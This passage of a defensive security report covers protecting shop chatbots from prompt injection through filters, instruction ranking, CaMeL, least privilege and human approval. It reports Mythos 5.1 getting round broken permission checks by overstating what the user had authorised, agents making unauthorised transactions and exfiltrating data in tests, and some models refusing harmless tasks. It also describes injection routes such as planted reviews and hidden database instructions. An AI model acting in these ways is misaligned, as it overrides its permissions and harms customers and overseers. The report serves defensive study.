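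The paper's summary also understates how well the combined defences worked without an output filter. They leaked something in 23 of 5,000 messages, but the worst score was 0.10, too low for even one secret to have leaked. The combination therefore protected all three secrets for longer than any single instruction did, though it revealed fragments of the prompt.

In a further test with only each supplier's normal safeguards on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 100 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 3,000 messages to reveal all three in one reply. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

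Swept AI sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product. The paper's most useful advice is to keep passwords out of the system prompt altogether, which costs nothing. The failures it reports are also typical. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that published defences which do well against fixed lists of known attacks have generally failed against attackers who adapt to them.

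### Training models to rank instructions

Model suppliers can train a model to rank an operator's instructions above text from users or web pages. Training presents the model with conflicts between the two and rewards it for following the operator. A shop that rents the model gets this protection with it.

Developers now use machine-written attacks in training. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections, then used them to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. It used the same approach for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones in the company's own tests, with the indirect figure up from 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had also described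 weaker resistance to indirect attacks in the previous generation.

OpenAI's own tests use GPT-Red, so they mostly measure resistance to the kind of attacker the model trained against. The security company Gray Swan provided an outside test with 1,810 attacks from its contests in early 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The contest attacks were evidently harder to resist than those in OpenAI's own indirect tests, where the success rate of 0.21% per attempt would give attackers only about a 3% chance over 15 attempts.

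In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's September models, says that resistance to indirect injection has improved again. It also identifies a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify.

That weakness matters a great deal to a shop. A customer who says a manager has approved her refund is claiming to meet the shop's rule rather than trying to override it, so even a model that ranks instructions perfectly could believe her and issue the refund.

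Resistance to jailbreaks can also fall between versions of a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying that tests showed its November models had become easier to jailbreak, and that it then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

The main drawback of this training is that models also refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that, in cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses legitimate ones more often. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in a prompt-injection benchmark. They suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks. A shop should therefore check how a more cautious model handles ordinary complaints before switching to it.

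### Filters on messages and replies

An input filter checks text before the model reads it. It can search for known attack phrases or use a classifier to flag messages that resemble an injection. This stops copied attacks with little effort, but attackers can keep rewording a message. In the April test, the input filter failed sooner than any of the instructions.

A topic filter has a similar weakness if it gives each message a single yes or no. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a furniture shop whose chatbot should answer only questions about furniture. An attacker may get an off-topic request past the filter by putting it in the same message as a genuine question about a sofa.

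AdvGuard, the detector that Nayan and colleagues built to catch attempts to extract a system prompt, checks only what the customer types. An instruction in a product review or tool result would bypass it and reach the model, so a shop that relies on filters needs one for every source of outside text.

A filter need not add much delay. AdvGuard took about 33 milliseconds per message on average, though a filter that calls a second large model will usually be slower and more expensive. Blocking honest customers is a bigger problem than delay, since they greatly outnumber attackers.

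Output filters check the reply before the customer sees it. They can reliably catch an exact password or canary, but they miss a paraphrased address. If the filter has to read the whole reply, the customer can't watch the answer appear word by word. A shop whose system prompt contains its returns policy can't copy the filter from the April test, because blocking every reply that quotes the prompt would stop the chatbot from telling customers how to return a lamp. The shop could instead restrict the filter to secrets and staff-only passages.

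Code can check links and images against a list of allowed sites rather than forbidden ones. If the chat window loads images only from the shop's own website, an attacker can't make it send a conversation to his server by placing an image in the reply. The filter only has to check the image's address, so it can block the attack without detecting it. The drawback is that the chatbot can't show anything from another site, such as a courier's tracking map, until somebody adds that site to the list.

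### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

Some defences mark outside text as data, train models to rank instructions, or detect injections. All of them depend on separating instructions from data. David C argues in an article for the National Cyber Security Centre that these defences impose a distinction the model does not have, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

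David C argues that this makes the remaining risk permanent. Developers should assume that an attacker who controls the model's output can use every tool connected to it, and work out the worst that could happen. If the business can't accept that outcome, a language model may be the wrong technology. David C also advises companies to distrust any product claimed to stop prompt injection completely.

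SQL injection became rare only after years of break-ins pushed developers towards safer designs. David C fears a similar wave of break-ins as companies add language models to most of their software, this time without an equivalent fix.

The model's improved scores don't refute this argument. A resistance rate of 99.79% means some attacks still succeed, and an attacker who finds one can use it again. Designs that accept that attackers can manipulate the model, and limit what it can do as a result, answer the argument better.

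### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In their simplest design, the model chooses from a short list of actions and never reads the results. If a customer writes "I can't find my receipt", the model might choose the action that displays a link to their latest order. Instructions planted in a review can't affect the choice, because the model never reads reviews. However, the chatbot also can't explain the order it has just found, and it fails on any request the developers didn't anticipate.

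Another of their designs deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give her a large discount. The model turns the request into a search of current offers, and software then removes her message. Her instruction is no longer in the context when the model states the price, but the model may also have lost details it needed to answer her well.

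CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows more complicated tasks. For example, Asha might ask the shop's chatbot to email her a summary of a lamp's reviews.

1. A planning model reads her request and descriptions of the available tools, but no reviews. It writes a short program that fetches the reviews, has them summarised and sends the summary to the address on her account.
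2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and can apply the shop's rules before every tool call.

A planted review can't add a refund or a second recipient, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the review. It can still make the summary false, since the guarantee covers only which actions are possible. A fake review could also trigger an action that the user made dependent on the reviews, such as a purchase if Asha had asked the chatbot to buy the lamp provided its reviews were good.

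The rules in the third step add further protection by letting CaMeL check each message separately. They could, for example, forbid sending order details to an address that came from a review. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox, which restricts a program to certain systems, can't distinguish a legitimate email from one carrying stolen data once it allows email.

CaMeL addresses the problem David C describes without contradicting him. Its second model is as easy to confuse as any other, but the software around the model provides the separation. His article cites the paper that introduced CaMeL, and the designs by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, as examples of the approach it recommends.

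### What CaMeL costs

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one AI agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 tasks containing injections on each of five models, without CaMeL's optional rules about data. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

The remaining attacks exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration on GPT-5.2, a database of job applicants contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the text from the database as data, but pasted a summary of it into its request to a messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. After Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the software so that agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

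On another benchmark, with no attacks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separating the instructions from the data reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Developers also have to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program before it receives any output.

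CaMeL had little measured benefit for the strongest models. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may have scored zero only because the benchmark's attacks are too weak, since large-scale red teaming has broken every leading model it tested. If a shop adds CaMeL to a strong model, its chatbot will complete fewer tasks in exchange for protection against those stronger attacks. That seems worthwhile for a chatbot that reads outsiders' emails and can send replies, but not for one that only answers questions about opening hours.

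A bigger limitation for shops is that CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy. That makes sense for a personal assistant whose user is its owner, but a shop's user is a stranger and may be the attacker. CaMeL can protect Asha from a planted review, but if she falsely claims that a lamp was broken and asks for a refund, the planning model may write a program that pays her.

### Least privilege in the shop

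Authorisation checks work even if every defence above has failed. They follow the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its task. David C's article quotes a version for language models from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. A chatbot talking to Asha should therefore be able to do only what Asha could do on the website.

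The shop can apply this by assuming that an attacker chooses every tool call and writes every reply, then asking what damage is still possible. The limits below are examples.

| What the model can use | Limit in ordinary code | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Takes the account from the login session; returns only fields the customer may see | Read that customer's own orders |
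| Refunds | Pays the original card, up to £50 per order and £100 per account each month | Obtain refunds for false damage claims within those limits |
| Email address changes | Waits for confirmation through the old address | Send the customer an unwanted confirmation request |
| Document search | Covers only public pages | Misquote them |
| Outgoing email | Uses fixed templates and the address on the account | Send that customer a nuisance message |
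| Displayed reply | Shows plain text, with links and images only from the shop's site | Lie, insult or make false promises |
| The model itself | Limits messages and tokens per account | Get off-topic work done up to the limit |

An attacker using her own customer account can't reach anyone else's records, even if she fully controls the model. She can still get the system prompt, some free computing and an embarrassing screenshot. She can also make false refund claims. The monthly limit restricts her total refunds, whereas with only a £50 limit on each order, a customer with 20 orders could take £1,000. She could open more accounts to get around the monthly limit, so the shop would need to watch for that too.

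If an outsider plants a review that takes over the model during Asha's conversation, he gets Asha's permissions. The model can read her orders but can't send them to him, and if it refunds her lamp, the money goes to her card. The most serious remaining attack is to deceive her, for example with a reply that directs her to phone a false support number and read out her card details. A filter for links won't catch a phone number in ordinary text. The shop could block every number except its own, but the chatbot could still give her other bad advice.

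These limits take engineering work and remove some functions that honest customers want. For example, a customer who has lost access to her old email address can't confirm a change through the chatbot, so staff must verify her identity another way. The limits also work only where someone has written the check, and Meta's recovery software lacked it.

The shop can also use failed checks to detect an attack. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their methods, so rejected tool calls may reveal an early attempt. One request for somebody else's order may be a typing mistake, but 50 from the same account in an hour are probably deliberate.

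### When human approval helps

Some decisions depend on facts that code can't check, such as whether Asha's £80 lamp arrived broken. Having a member of staff review refunds above £50 makes sense because there are few such refunds, each involves a significant amount, and the reviewer can look at the photo and the order record.

Approval becomes less useful as the number of requests grows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. They also point out that approval is harder by voice than on a screen. A caller who hears a new email address read aloud may not notice that it differs from hers by one letter.

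Even an attentive reviewer fails if she doesn't see the same information as the model, as with the support email that had one version for people and another for software. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which the model drafts a harmless-looking email that carries private data in characters the screen doesn't display. A reviewer who reads every visible word and approves the email still sends out the data.

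An attacker can deceive a human reviewer if the model writes the summary she relies on. Suppose the approval screen says that the customer has sent a photo of a broken lamp and qualifies for a refund. An attacker who controls the model can invent both statements, and the reviewer has no independent evidence to check them against. Ordinary code should instead fill in the screen with the order record, the original message, the photo, and the exact amount and recipient. After the reviewer approves, the software should carry out exactly that action, without letting the model change it.

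Code should also determine when an agent asks for approval. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to pause and ask the user. OpenAI reports that in simulated workplaces with ambiguous tasks, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, that rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but the rate of data exfiltration stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

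Having the model ask first is a worthwhile improvement, but it only works if the model asks, and an attacker who controls the model can make it skip the question. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 has sometimes worked around broken permission checks without any attacker involved, including by overstating what the user had authorised. If the refund software itself holds every payment above £50 until a member of staff approves it, the model can't skip the approval.

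Customers can also approve some actions if they are asked a specific question. Willison, quoted by VentureBeat, thinks it is unfair to expect people who aren't programmers to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Asha can't be expected to judge whether a review has manipulated the chatbot, but she can say whether she wants to change the email address on her account, provided that the shop's own software asks her and shows her the new address.
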